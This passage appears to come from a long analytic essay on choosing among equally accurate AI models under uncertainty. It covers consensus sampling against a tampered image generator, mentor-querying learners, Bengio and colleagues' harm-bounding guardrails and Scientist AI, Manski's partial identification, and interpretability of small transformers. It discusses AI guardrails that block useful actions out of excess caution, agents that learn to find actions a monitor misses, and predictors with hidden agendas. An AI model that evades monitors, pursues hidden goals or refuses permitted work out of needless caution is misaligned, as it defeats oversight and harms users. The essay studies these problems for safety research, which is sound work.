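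Cohen accepted that nobody yet knew how to extract a varied set of candidates from a neural network, and called this a clear problem that others could work on. Demski thought the approach had already reached diminishing returns.

Demski also worried about what happens when no candidate is completely right. Suppose a system imitates Sally, and two candidates have equal posteriors. The harmless one predicts her opinions about flowers well, and the dangerous one predicts her opinions about butter well. Sally then talks about butter three times, and each remark is five times as likely under the dangerous candidate. The odds become 125 to 1 in favor of the dangerous candidate, and with α at 1% the harmless one drops out. The theorem would make this unlikely if the true candidate were on the list. Cohen answered that there should also be harmless candidates that predict her opinions about butter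 well, so the outcome still depends on the total weight of each kind. That helps if the system considers every reasonable candidate, but not if it has only the few that somebody trained.

### Later methods

Later work has relaxed some of these requirements. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not require priors. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Its score is the chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe. This is the product of the chances for each step, so small risks accumulate. If the learner has a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a less than 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000.

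They first prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor about an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, both the share of steps on which the learner asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero over time. The class can be infinite, so the learner doesn't have to list every candidate, but it must contain the mentor's true behaviour.

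The learner also has to judge unfamiliar situations by familiar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Two situations that look alike to the learner but call for opposite actions would break this assumption, as a sudden loss of grip broke the smoothness assumption for the delivery robot.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, look for agreement among separate AI models that write text or draw images. Two good models rarely produce exactly the same paragraph, so the method compares the probabilities that they assign to it. Suppose there are three models, and at least two of them are safe. The method picks a model at random, takes an output from it, and accepts the output with this probability:

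average of the two lowest probabilities / average of all three

If every model gives an output a probability of 0.2, the method always accepts it. If two models give it 0.001 and the third gives it 0.4, the method accepts it only 0.7% of the time, because the output is probably peculiar to the third model. After R rejections in a row, the method abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the two safest models. This bound holds even if nobody knows which two models are safest or which outputs are unsafe.

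Kalai and colleagues tested this with three copies of an image generator, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a copy at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, the method returned no tampered pictures with R set to either 1 or 4, but it abstained on 37% of the prompts when R was 1 and never when R was 4. Thirty prompts are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 12%, and the test was easy because the tampering copy gave its own pictures a probability of 1. *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, a variant proposed in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also identifies unsafe models and excludes them from the group decision.

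This approach uses a handful of separate models, which takes much less computation than searching for many candidates inside one network. But it needs several safe models whose outputs overlap, and for long texts the overlap can be so small that the method nearly always abstains. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem. If the models share a weakness, such as a prompt that defeats every model's safeguards, they will agree on an unsafe output and the method will return it.

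### When every system asks at once

Some decisions can't wait for a human to answer. Demski gave the example of a self-driving car that asks for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen proposed warning the human driver a few moments before the car might need them, though this would cause some false alarms. The warning works only for trouble that the car can predict.

Christiano was also concerned that many systems might abstain together. Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, about 100 cars need help at any moment, and 150 human operators are almost always enough. But the cars all use the same candidates, so an unfamiliar event, such as volcanic ash, could make the candidates disagree in every car at once, leaving 10,000 cars waiting for 150 operators.

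Kosoy suggested avoiding this by starting with a single AI project, which would work out how to organise a world with many such systems. One project can't overwhelm its supervisors in that way, but companies and governments would have to hold back their other systems until it had finished.

### Questions with nobody to ask

The imitator can always ask the demonstrator, because the correct answer is by definition whatever the demonstrator would do. With an uncheckable question, there may be no one to ask. If two candidates disagree about whether low-dose radiation causes mutations in proportion to the dose or to its square, no expert can supply the answer, so the system can only decline to answer.

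The limits on the number of queries all assume that the system receives an answer whenever it asks. When nobody answers, those limits no longer apply, because the system learns nothing and abstains every time the same disagreement comes up. Meanwhile, whoever sets the permitted dose still has to choose a number, even if they choose to keep the old one.

Asking someone who doesn't know can be worse than declining to answer. In the vault example, suppose the thief leaves a perfect fake. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there. The system detects the disagreement and asks the human judge, who looks at the video and sees a diamond. If the system treats the judge's answer as true, it discards the translator, and from then on the remaining candidates agree.

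## Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible candidate

A decision-maker who can't test the candidates or ask anybody may still be able to act, because some decisions require only an upper limit on the harm. Suppose that in the city with three possible epidemics, one infected person in a hundred needs a hospital bed. The candidates then predict peaks of about 150, 1,500 and 6,900 patients. If the city has 7,000 beds, it has enough whichever candidate is right. If it has 1,000, officials know that the shortage won't exceed 5,900 beds, provided that one of the three is accurate.

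### What the data allow without a model

Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and some credible assumptions narrow it to a range, but even unlimited data of the same kind would not narrow it to a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the idea with missing data. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 patients, lose touch with 200, and find that 200 of the other 800 have died. The death rate is 20% if all the missing patients are alive and 40% if they are all dead. The range is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of the patients are missing, and it would be just as wide if the study had followed a million patients and lost the same share. To get a single figure, the researchers would have to assume something about the missing patients, such as that they died at the same rate as the others. That assumption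 would be wrong if many of them stopped replying because they had died.

In a drug trial, researchers never see the outcome that each patient would have had in the other group. Suppose that 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients die in a randomized trial. Out of 100 typical patients, 60 would therefore die with the drug and 50 without it. The number who would die either way can't be more than 50, and it can't be less than 10 because 60 + 50 is 10 more than the number of patients. The table shows the two extremes.

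| Patients out of 100 | Drug causes as few deaths as possible | Drug causes as many deaths as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 50 | 10 |
| Die only with the drug | 10 | 50 |
| Die only without the drug | 0 | 40 |
| Live either way | 40 | 0 |

The drug therefore caused between 10 and 50 of the 60 deaths among treated patients, or between 17% and 83%. The limits on the overlap between two groups are called Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who published them in 1951. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p is the death rate with the drug and q the rate without it, then

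max(0, p − q) / p ≤ share of treated deaths that the drug caused ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

They also show that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. For the earlier trial in which half the patients in each arm died, the formula gives a range from 0 to 100%.

A court that asks whether the drug more probably than not caused a death could not decide if it knew only that the probability was between 17% and 83%. But if 60% of treated patients and only 25% of untreated patients had died, the probability would be at least 35/60, or 58%. The court could then rule against the manufacturer without knowing the exact figure. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often required evidence that an exposure at least doubled the risk. In a trial without bias, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of at least 50% that the exposure caused the harm, although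 the probability can also be that high when the risk rises by less.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

If the drug never saves anyone who would otherwise die, only the middle column of the table is possible, and the share is 17%. A weaker assumption is that patients who would die without the drug are at least as likely as average to die with it. Then at least 30 of those 50 patients (60%) would die either way, so the drug caused at most 30 of the 60 deaths, and the share is between 17% and 50%. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) calls Fréchet bounds often overly conservative and finds that assumptions as weak as this can narrow them substantially.

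Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. *What Do Controlled Experiments Reveal about Outcomes When Treatments Vary?* (Manski, 1993) illustrated this with the Perry Preschool Project, an early-education programme that began in Michigan in 1962. By age 19, 67% of the children in the programme had finished high school, compared with 49% of a control group. Manski asked what the graduation rate would be if only some children took part, without knowing how those children would be chosen.

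| Assumption | Possible graduation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 100% |
| How a child would do with the programme is statistically independent of how the child would do without it | 33% to 83% |
| The programme never stops a child from graduating | 49% to 67% |

The widest range extends far beyond the two observed rates because, at worst, every child might get whichever option was worse for that child.

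Such wide ranges have put people off the method. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested worst-case limits for surveys in which some people don't answer, but Cochran later considered them too wide to be useful. Manski thinks that researchers who get a wide range should admit that they can't draw a stronger conclusion. Several wide ranges can be informative together. In one of Manski's examples, the data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%, which follows from the two widest ranges alone.

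Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive similar bounds on what an AI system will do in a new setting. In their example, observers have watched a medical AI choose between two treatments and know what each treatment does. They want to predict its choice for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of how the AI understands the disease fit all the observations, but they favour different treatments. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the AI expects from one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observers can't rule out either choice. If the whole range were above zero, they could predict the choice without knowing which model was right, provided the AI picks the treatment it expects to work best.

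### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail program that estimates an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is above a threshold. They illustrate the bound with a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. That member could be outvoted, but the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest estimate any member gives.

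Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to ignore. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the prediction from the theory with the largest product. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other. Another theory can then have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, so the chosen prediction is at least as high as the true probability. The proof shows that this eventually happens, but it doesn't provide a way to tell when there are enough data.

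The general bound also covers observations that depend on one another, such as the results of a system's own earlier actions. It uses the α rule from the chemical plant example, which keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all more likely ones. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories kept. The table applies both rules to three theories.

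| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × harm | Share compared with α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.6/0.6 = 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1/1 = 0.1 |

With α at 0.2, the rule keeps A and B, and the bound is 0.05. With α at 0.05, it also keeps C, and the bound is 0.9. The rule for independent data also picks C. The posterior average, the sum of the products, is 0.111. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would therefore allow the action based on the bound with α at 0.2, but block it based on the average. Taking the highest estimate can be less cautious than averaging if the rule has already dropped a theory with a higher estimate.

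### When the bound is guaranteed

To guarantee the bound, Bengio and colleagues adapt the theorem about keeping the true candidate among the imitator's leaders. Write δ for the chance of failure that the user will accept, and P(truth) for the prior of the true theory. If

α < δ × P(truth)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct for every action at every time.

The proof starts from the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which never rises on average when the observations come from that theory. If a share price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling at that point. The same bound applies to the reciprocal, so the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most 5%.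 If the posterior never falls below that level, and α is set lower than that level, the rule always keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true one.

Suppose A, B and C each started with a prior of 1/3. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. With α at 0.05, δ has to be above 0.15, so the guarantee is weaker than 85%. With α at 0.2, δ has to be above 0.6, so the guarantee is weaker than 40%. The bound of 0.05 on the chance of harm is therefore not a useful guarantee, since the chance is 90% if C is the true theory, which it may be. Nobody knows which theory is true, so α has to be low enough for whichever theory has the smallest prior among those that might be true.

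### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm is described by ten features, which are either present or absent, and a hidden rule determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around it. The agent can see the features but has to infer the rule from the rewards, starting with 1,024 equally likely possibilities. If any single reward is above a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms that pay best are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

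An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm. The table compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with the α rule at two extreme settings.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|
| True probability | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Posterior average | No deaths at strict thresholds, frequent deaths at looser ones |
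| Rule for independent data | Few deaths, little reward |
| α rule, α close to 0 | Few deaths, little reward |
| α rule, α close to 1 | Frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |

Even the guardrail with access to the truth allowed many deaths at the 10% threshold, because an agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying. Keeping the risk over the whole episode at 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per step.

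With α in the middle of its range, the α rule did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse, so the experiment doesn't show that the bound is better than averaging. But the setting favoured averaging, because the prior exactly matched the way the experimenters drew the hidden rules, and a real system's prior could be badly wrong.

A 95% guarantee in this experiment would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With much larger values, the estimate was still at or above the true probability far more often than the theorem requires, mostly because it overestimated the danger of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low.

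### Theories that block everything

Suppose a theory matches the true one on everything observed so far but predicts that any new kind of action will cause a disaster. Only a new kind of action could refute it, and the guardrail blocks those. If the theory's posterior is 2% and α is 1%, the guardrail keeps it forever and the system never does anything new. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm and still fit any amount of data, and they list overcaution as an open problem. Raising α to 3% would remove this theory, but also remove any theory with the same posterior whose warning was correct.

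One suggestion is to learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless actions. If the mentor does something that the alarming theory predicts will be disastrous and no disaster follows, the theory is refuted. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when the pursuit of reward looks risky. In the long run, its average reward is at least close to the best mentor's, so overcaution loses it little reward compared with following that mentor. The agent's own policy also doesn't cause any given event that is simple to describe until a mentor has caused it. But if every mentor is also too afraid to take a useful action, the alarming theory may never be refuted.

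*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that compares the chance of harm if the system gives an answer with the chance if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. If the limit is a doubling of the odds and the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the system would give an answer that raised the chance to 1.5%, but not one that raised it to 3%. A theory that predicts disaster whatever the system does would no longer block the answer.

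The newer guardrail also uses a single estimate of the posterior probability of harm, not the highest estimate among several theories. An alarming theory with a posterior of 0.01% can therefore add at most 0.01 percentage points to that estimate, even if the theory is correct. The safety argument for this design is relative to the posterior, so it doesn't cover a hazard that the data don't reveal. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which might not be true for a system that warns operators about a failing reactor.

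### The search for a cautious theory

To calculate the bound, the guardrail has to find the most alarming plausible theory for each proposed action while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues say that working out which theories the α rule keeps is much harder than estimating the posterior. They suggest training a neural network in advance to propose plausible theories, which would leave less work to do at run time. They also suggest using partial theories of the world instead of complete ones, much as people imagine what could go wrong before doing something dangerous.

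A search that misses a theory can only make the bound too low. With α at 0.05, a search that found A and B but not C would report a bound of 0.05 instead of 0.9. The actions that pass will tend to include those whose dangers the search missed, a selection effect that also occurs when developers select models by their test scores. An agent might even learn to look for such actions.

### If none of the theories is true

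The guarantee requires realizability, which means that the true theory is among the candidates. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online essay about the bound, objects that the guarantee disappears completely if this condition fails. The essay argues that checking whether the candidates include a theory that is accurate about every relevant danger would be as hard as the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

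For independent data, Bengio and colleagues partly address the case where no candidate theory is true. The posterior then converges on the theories closest to the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and these can replace the true theory in the proof. But the closest theory might predict ordinary cases very well and still be wrong about a rare case with serious consequences.

The bound can also be correct without the guarantee. The rule only has to keep one theory that predicts at least as much harm as will occur, even if that theory is wrong about everything else. For example, an engineer who overestimates the strength of a storm can still design a bridge that survives it. Including a wide range of pessimistic theories therefore offers some protection when the true theory is missing, but it also increases the chance that one of them will block something harmless. No list of theories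 protects against a danger nobody has thought of. Manski's approach has the same limit, because it assumes the decision-maker can list every possible state of the world.

### Worst case, average case and regret

Even when the range is correct, people can reasonably disagree about what to do. Manski compares three decision rules. The first is to maximise expected welfare, which means assigning each possibility a probability and choosing the option with the highest average welfare. The second, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The third, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available alternative would have.

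Suppose a health service can give all its patients either a standard treatment, with a survival rate between 50% and 60%, or a new one, with a rate between 40% and 90%.

| | Standard treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Worst survival rate | 50% | 40% |
| Average, if every rate in the range is equally likely | 55% | 65% |
| Largest regret | 90 − 50 = 40 points | 60 − 40 = 20 points |

The maximin rule favours the standard treatment, and the other two rules favour the new one. If the service can split its patients, minimax regret assigns two thirds of them to the new treatment. If the new treatment turns out to be 20 points worse, two thirds of the patients bear that loss, an average of about 13 points over all patients. If it turns out to be 40 points better, the other third miss that gain, which also averages about 13. The largest regret is therefore lower than with either treatment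 alone. Splitting isn't possible for a single decision that affects everybody, such as whether to inject sulphur into the stratosphere.

Averaging works well over many decisions with modest stakes, because the good and bad results roughly balance out if the probabilities are about right. Averaging is harder to defend when a single failure would be irreversible and the probabilities are little more than opinion. If two candidates are tied on all the evidence, the average depends on priors that have not been corrected by data.

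The cautious bound also depends on the priors. Small changes in a prior usually don't affect it, but a change that moves a theory across the cut-off can shift it a lot. Suppose C's posterior were 1% instead of 10%, with A at 66% and B at 33%. The average would fall from about 11% to 3%. With α at 0.05, the rule would drop C, so the bound would fall from 90% to 5%. That could change the decision from a firm refusal to permission.

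A bound on harm also leaves out what people lose when the guardrail blocks an action. If A or B is true, refusing a new vaccine might lead to thousands of deaths, which minimax regret would count. Manski and two colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. They kept several climate models without choosing a best one, and weighed the cost of cutting emissions too much against the damage from cutting them too little.

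## Choosing between equally accurate candidates on grounds other than tests

Preparing for the worst that any plausible candidate predicts can be expensive, so people often want a reason to prefer one candidate even when all of them have predicted equally well. Equally accurate predictions leave the prior odds unchanged, so the reason has to come from the prior. People defend a prior by pointing to a candidate's simplicity, its agreement with known laws, how it was made, or its internal workings. Researchers can test how well each ground works on questions with known answers, even if they can't check the answer they need.

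### Short descriptions

A common measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that makes a candidate's predictions. A simplicity prior, the kind Christiano and Cohen assumed, halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit.

Counting explains part of why this works. Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs have L bits or less. A rule that is wrong on more than a share p of questions passes n random checks with a probability below (1 − p)ⁿ, so

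chance that any such rule of up to L bits passes < 2ᴸ⁺¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ

For rules of up to 20 bits, an error rate of 1% and 3,000 checks, this limit is about one in six million, so a 20-bit rule that passes is almost certainly right at least 99% of the time on questions like those in the checks. For rules of up to 1,000 bits, the limit would fall below 100% only after about 70,000 checks.

The calculation would give the same guarantee for any list of two million rules, provided somebody fixed the list before seeing the data, so it doesn't show that short rules are truer than long ones. It also doesn't identify which questions make up the remaining 1%, and they could be the consequential ones.

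Modern neural networks can represent far too many rules for this kind of proof, yet they often predict new cases well. Researchers usually attribute this to a bias toward simpler models among the many that fit the data perfectly. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that the classical proof is about the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no such proof exists for the simplicity of an individual model. It also describes research in which the simplicity bias of standard networks suited image classification but not data in tables. A preference for simplicity that has worked well on some kinds of problem therefore may not work as well on others.

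### Simple by whose standard

A candidate's length also depends on the programming language it is written in. Translating it into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but if the translator takes 1,000 bits, changing the language can reverse the order of two candidates whose lengths differ by only ten bits. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor a computer can run corresponds to some measure of description length. Every such predictor therefore favours simplicity by some standard, so simplicity alone isn't enough to choose between them.

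Even with an agreed standard of simplicity, the shorter candidate can be wrong. Castle Bravo's designers assumed that lithium-7 is inert, a shorter claim than the true one, which is that it is inert only to slow neutrons. For low-dose radiation, simplicity barely helps to choose between a straight line and a parabola through the origin, because each has one adjustable number.

A predictor that errs only rarely is a harder case. Suppose it consists of the accurate program plus an instruction to answer wrongly on one particular input, which takes 30 bits to specify. Its prior probability is about a billionth of the accurate program's. But there are about a billion such inputs, so a program drawn at random from the prior is about as likely to have one such flaw as to be the accurate one.

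Most of these flaws would hardly matter, because each affects one input in a billion. An exception such as "when nobody can check the answer" affects far more inputs, and it might add only ten bits to a program that already tracks who can check what. The simplicity prior would then favour the accurate program by only about 1,000 to 1. The flawed program might even be shorter, a possibility Christiano and Cohen disagreed about when they discussed the ratio ε/δ.

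### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested which rule a preference for simplicity selects. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and the rest satisfied neither.

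All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The experimenters then tested them on 1,000 strings such as "))((", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six models accepted all 1,000, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the training examples, could change the share of these strings that a model rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

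Some of the models were trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that small weights are already a strong prior for short programs. In this experiment, weight decay made the models behave more alike, but it pushed models with one or three layers towards the counting rule and models with two layers towards the nesting rule. The network acts somewhat like the programming language in the earlier argument, because it affects which rule is simpler.

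Weight decay did remove one hidden flaw. Among 30 one-layer models trained without it, 18 judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, while none of the one-layer models trained with it did. Those 18 can't have relied on this rule for the familiar strings, because they scored at least 99% there and the rule would have scored only about 75%. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. The weight decay result is direct evidence that a preference for simplicity can remove a rule that ordinary tests don't reveal, although only in very small networks and for one kind of flaw.

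### Laws built into the model

Known laws can eliminate candidates that fit all the data. In the city of a million people with ten infected on day 0, exponential growth at a rate of 0.1 per day matches the early case counts as well as the SIR model does, but it predicts about 33 million infected people by day 150. The SIR equations keep the total number of people constant, so they can't predict more infected people than the city has. All three of the earlier epidemic candidates obey these equations, so the law doesn't help choose between them.

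Knowing what an outcome does not depend on can narrow the choice even more. In the earlier example of a machine with ten yes-or-no inputs, 1,000 checks of random combinations left 24 unchecked, so about 16.8 million rules were still possible. If engineers know that the tenth input has no effect, each unchecked combination must have the same answer as the one that differs only in that input, which a tester has probably checked. There is about a three-in-four chance that this leaves only one rule. But if the engineers are mistaken and the tenth input does matter in one of the unchecked combinations, that rule is wrong, and no other candidate is left to compare it with.

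Such knowledge has improved real models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which making models ignore irrelevant changes improved their predictions on unfamiliar data. In the prostate cancer study, requiring that predicted survival not rise with cancer stage removed an implausible pattern without reducing test accuracy. A network's design can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and none learned the counting rule.

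The climate models give a less clear result. NeuralGCM, which includes physical equations, gave a plausible land response to warmer seas, but so did DLESyM, which learned everything from data. Built-in physics may have helped NeuralGCM, but it wasn't necessary for a plausible response.

A built-in law also has to hold where people use the model. Models with Newton's law of gravity built in would all predict the same wrong orbit for Mercury. The Scientist AI design in Bengio and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes more generally that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. This lets evidence about the past support predictions of the future. But a mechanism can have operated in the past without anyone knowing about it; for example, fast neutrons were breaking up lithium-7 long before the Castle Bravo test.

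### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers might also trust a candidate because of how they made it. Two predictors can pass the same tests even if one has a goal and would give false answers to serve it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces this danger to the way developers train most AI systems. They first train the systems to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then reward answers that users like. LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, wants to change both steps.

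Its Scientist AI would learn from records that separate what somebody claimed from what is true. If a website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record shows only that the website made this claim. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements can be recorded as facts. The truth of any other claim is a latent variable, which the predictor has to infer because the data don't show it directly. The training procedure has to include the truth of a claim as one possible explanation for why the source made it.

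Suppose a bridge's builder and an independent inspector both say the bridge is safe. The builder would say so either way, so the builder's claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. The inspector says so about 95% of safe bridges and 10% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 9.5. If the bridge was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before these claims, the probability that it is safe is now 9.5/10.5, or about 90%. A model that only imitates text would learn that people call the bridge safe.

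The design therefore has separate questions for the two reporters in the vault example, since "the diamond is there" and "a judge says that the diamond is there" are different statements. This doesn't guarantee a true answer to the first question, but Bengio and colleagues expect one because a single fact can explain what many sources say in many contexts more briefly than separate explanations of each claim. A mistake that everybody shares could explain the same claims just as briefly, so the records also need direct measurements that contradict the mistake. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as an assumption and suggest testing it by asking a trained predictor about the same claim in both forms.

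The second change is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Suppose a forecast that a bank will fail causes a panic, and the bank fails. If developers kept whichever predictor proved most accurate after publication, they would favour predictors that make their own forecasts come true. In LawZero's design, training scores a predictor only by how far its answers are from the Bayesian posterior given a fixed set of records. The predictor may forecast what publishing its own answer would do, but developers may not reward or select it for those effects. If the bank fails, they can add that fact to the records for a later training run.

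### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the harm guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that, at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors are defined by sorting all the predictors that random initial weights could produce into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can multiply a band's dangerous share by at most C_bad. After training, no band's dangerous share can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so neither can the average over all bands.

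If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the limit is 100% and the theorem gives no protection. The proof is short, but the safety argument depends on the two factors being small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

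Bengio and colleagues note that the tiny number in the example depends on errors being independent, although the theorem doesn't require this. One misunderstanding, such as treating emotional dependence as a sign of recovery, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that misunderstanding, R_shell could be as high as 1%. Earlier experiments found that language models often share errors, so a single model's errors plausibly have common causes too.

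An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. Suppose a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and harm requires at least half of the squared error to lie in ten particular dimensions. Under the appendix's formula, the chance of this is below 10⁻³⁵⁰. According to the appendix, however, the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary a lot with little effect on the loss.

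One argument that C_bad should be small is that the training score does not depend on whether a predictor causes harm. Training would favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share a feature that it favours. Researchers could look for such a feature by checking whether anything visible to the training procedure distinguishes simulated dangerous predictors from others with the same loss.

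Searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors could also refute a low estimate of R_shell if it turned up many, but finding none wouldn't confirm the estimate. Sampling weights at random is little help, because they almost never give a loss as low as a trained network's. The paper reports no experiments, so this ground for trusting a predictor is still untested.

### What the argument leaves out

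The wider safety argument also assumes realizability, as the earlier bound on harm does. The records must be informative and must not have been selected to mislead. The prior must be neutral, and the paper suggests a simplicity prior, which has the problems with description length discussed earlier. Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have to be safe with the guardrail in place.

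Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, the safety of larger systems built around the predictor, and harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They treat whether the data reveal the hazard as a separate question. This matters for tied candidates because the design protects against a predictor that hides what it has computed, but can't supply missing evidence. If officials had only the early case counts, even a perfectly honest predictor would leave the three epidemics at their prior probabilities.

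The paper gives a partial answer to the problem of latent knowledge. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements in ordinary language that might help answer a question. The predictor gives each statement a probability, which contributes to the answer. Training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent, so it should penalise a plausible story that doesn't support the conclusion. According to the summary of a talk by Bengio in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

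The paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that a network might hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and that a hidden process might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It addresses the second danger by arguing that such predictors are rare. The first could arise in the vault, where the Explainer might be unable to put into words an attack that used physics unknown to humans.

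Most other criticisms address an earlier version of the proposal, published in 2025. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include instructions for building an AI agent. It also argues that no amount of data can identify the correct causal model without causal assumptions or the ability to act. A commenter replied that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, for example that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The essay's author answered that a system relying on human causal concepts would only index existing knowledge.

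The 2026 paper weakens the objection about causes. It rules out causes that come after their effects, and the records can include other people's experiments. But as the drug trial showed, even perfect experimental data can leave counterfactual questions unanswered.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the predictor lacks goals only as long as nobody adds software that acts on its answers. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone connects it to a board and plays the highest-rated move. The 2026 design puts any software that acts on the answers in separate code that people can audit, but no theorem about training can ensure that everyone who has the predictor will do the same.

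### Looking inside the candidates

The parentheses models had nearly equal scores on familiar strings, so Li and colleagues asked whether the models' internal workings on those strings would indicate which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. They looked at attention heads, components that determine how much weight a transformer gives to each part of its input. In some models, a head's weights separated positions where the string so far contained more closing than opening parentheses from other positions. That distinction matters for the nesting rule but not for the counting rule.

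They predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if it had a head that did this on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings had such a head.

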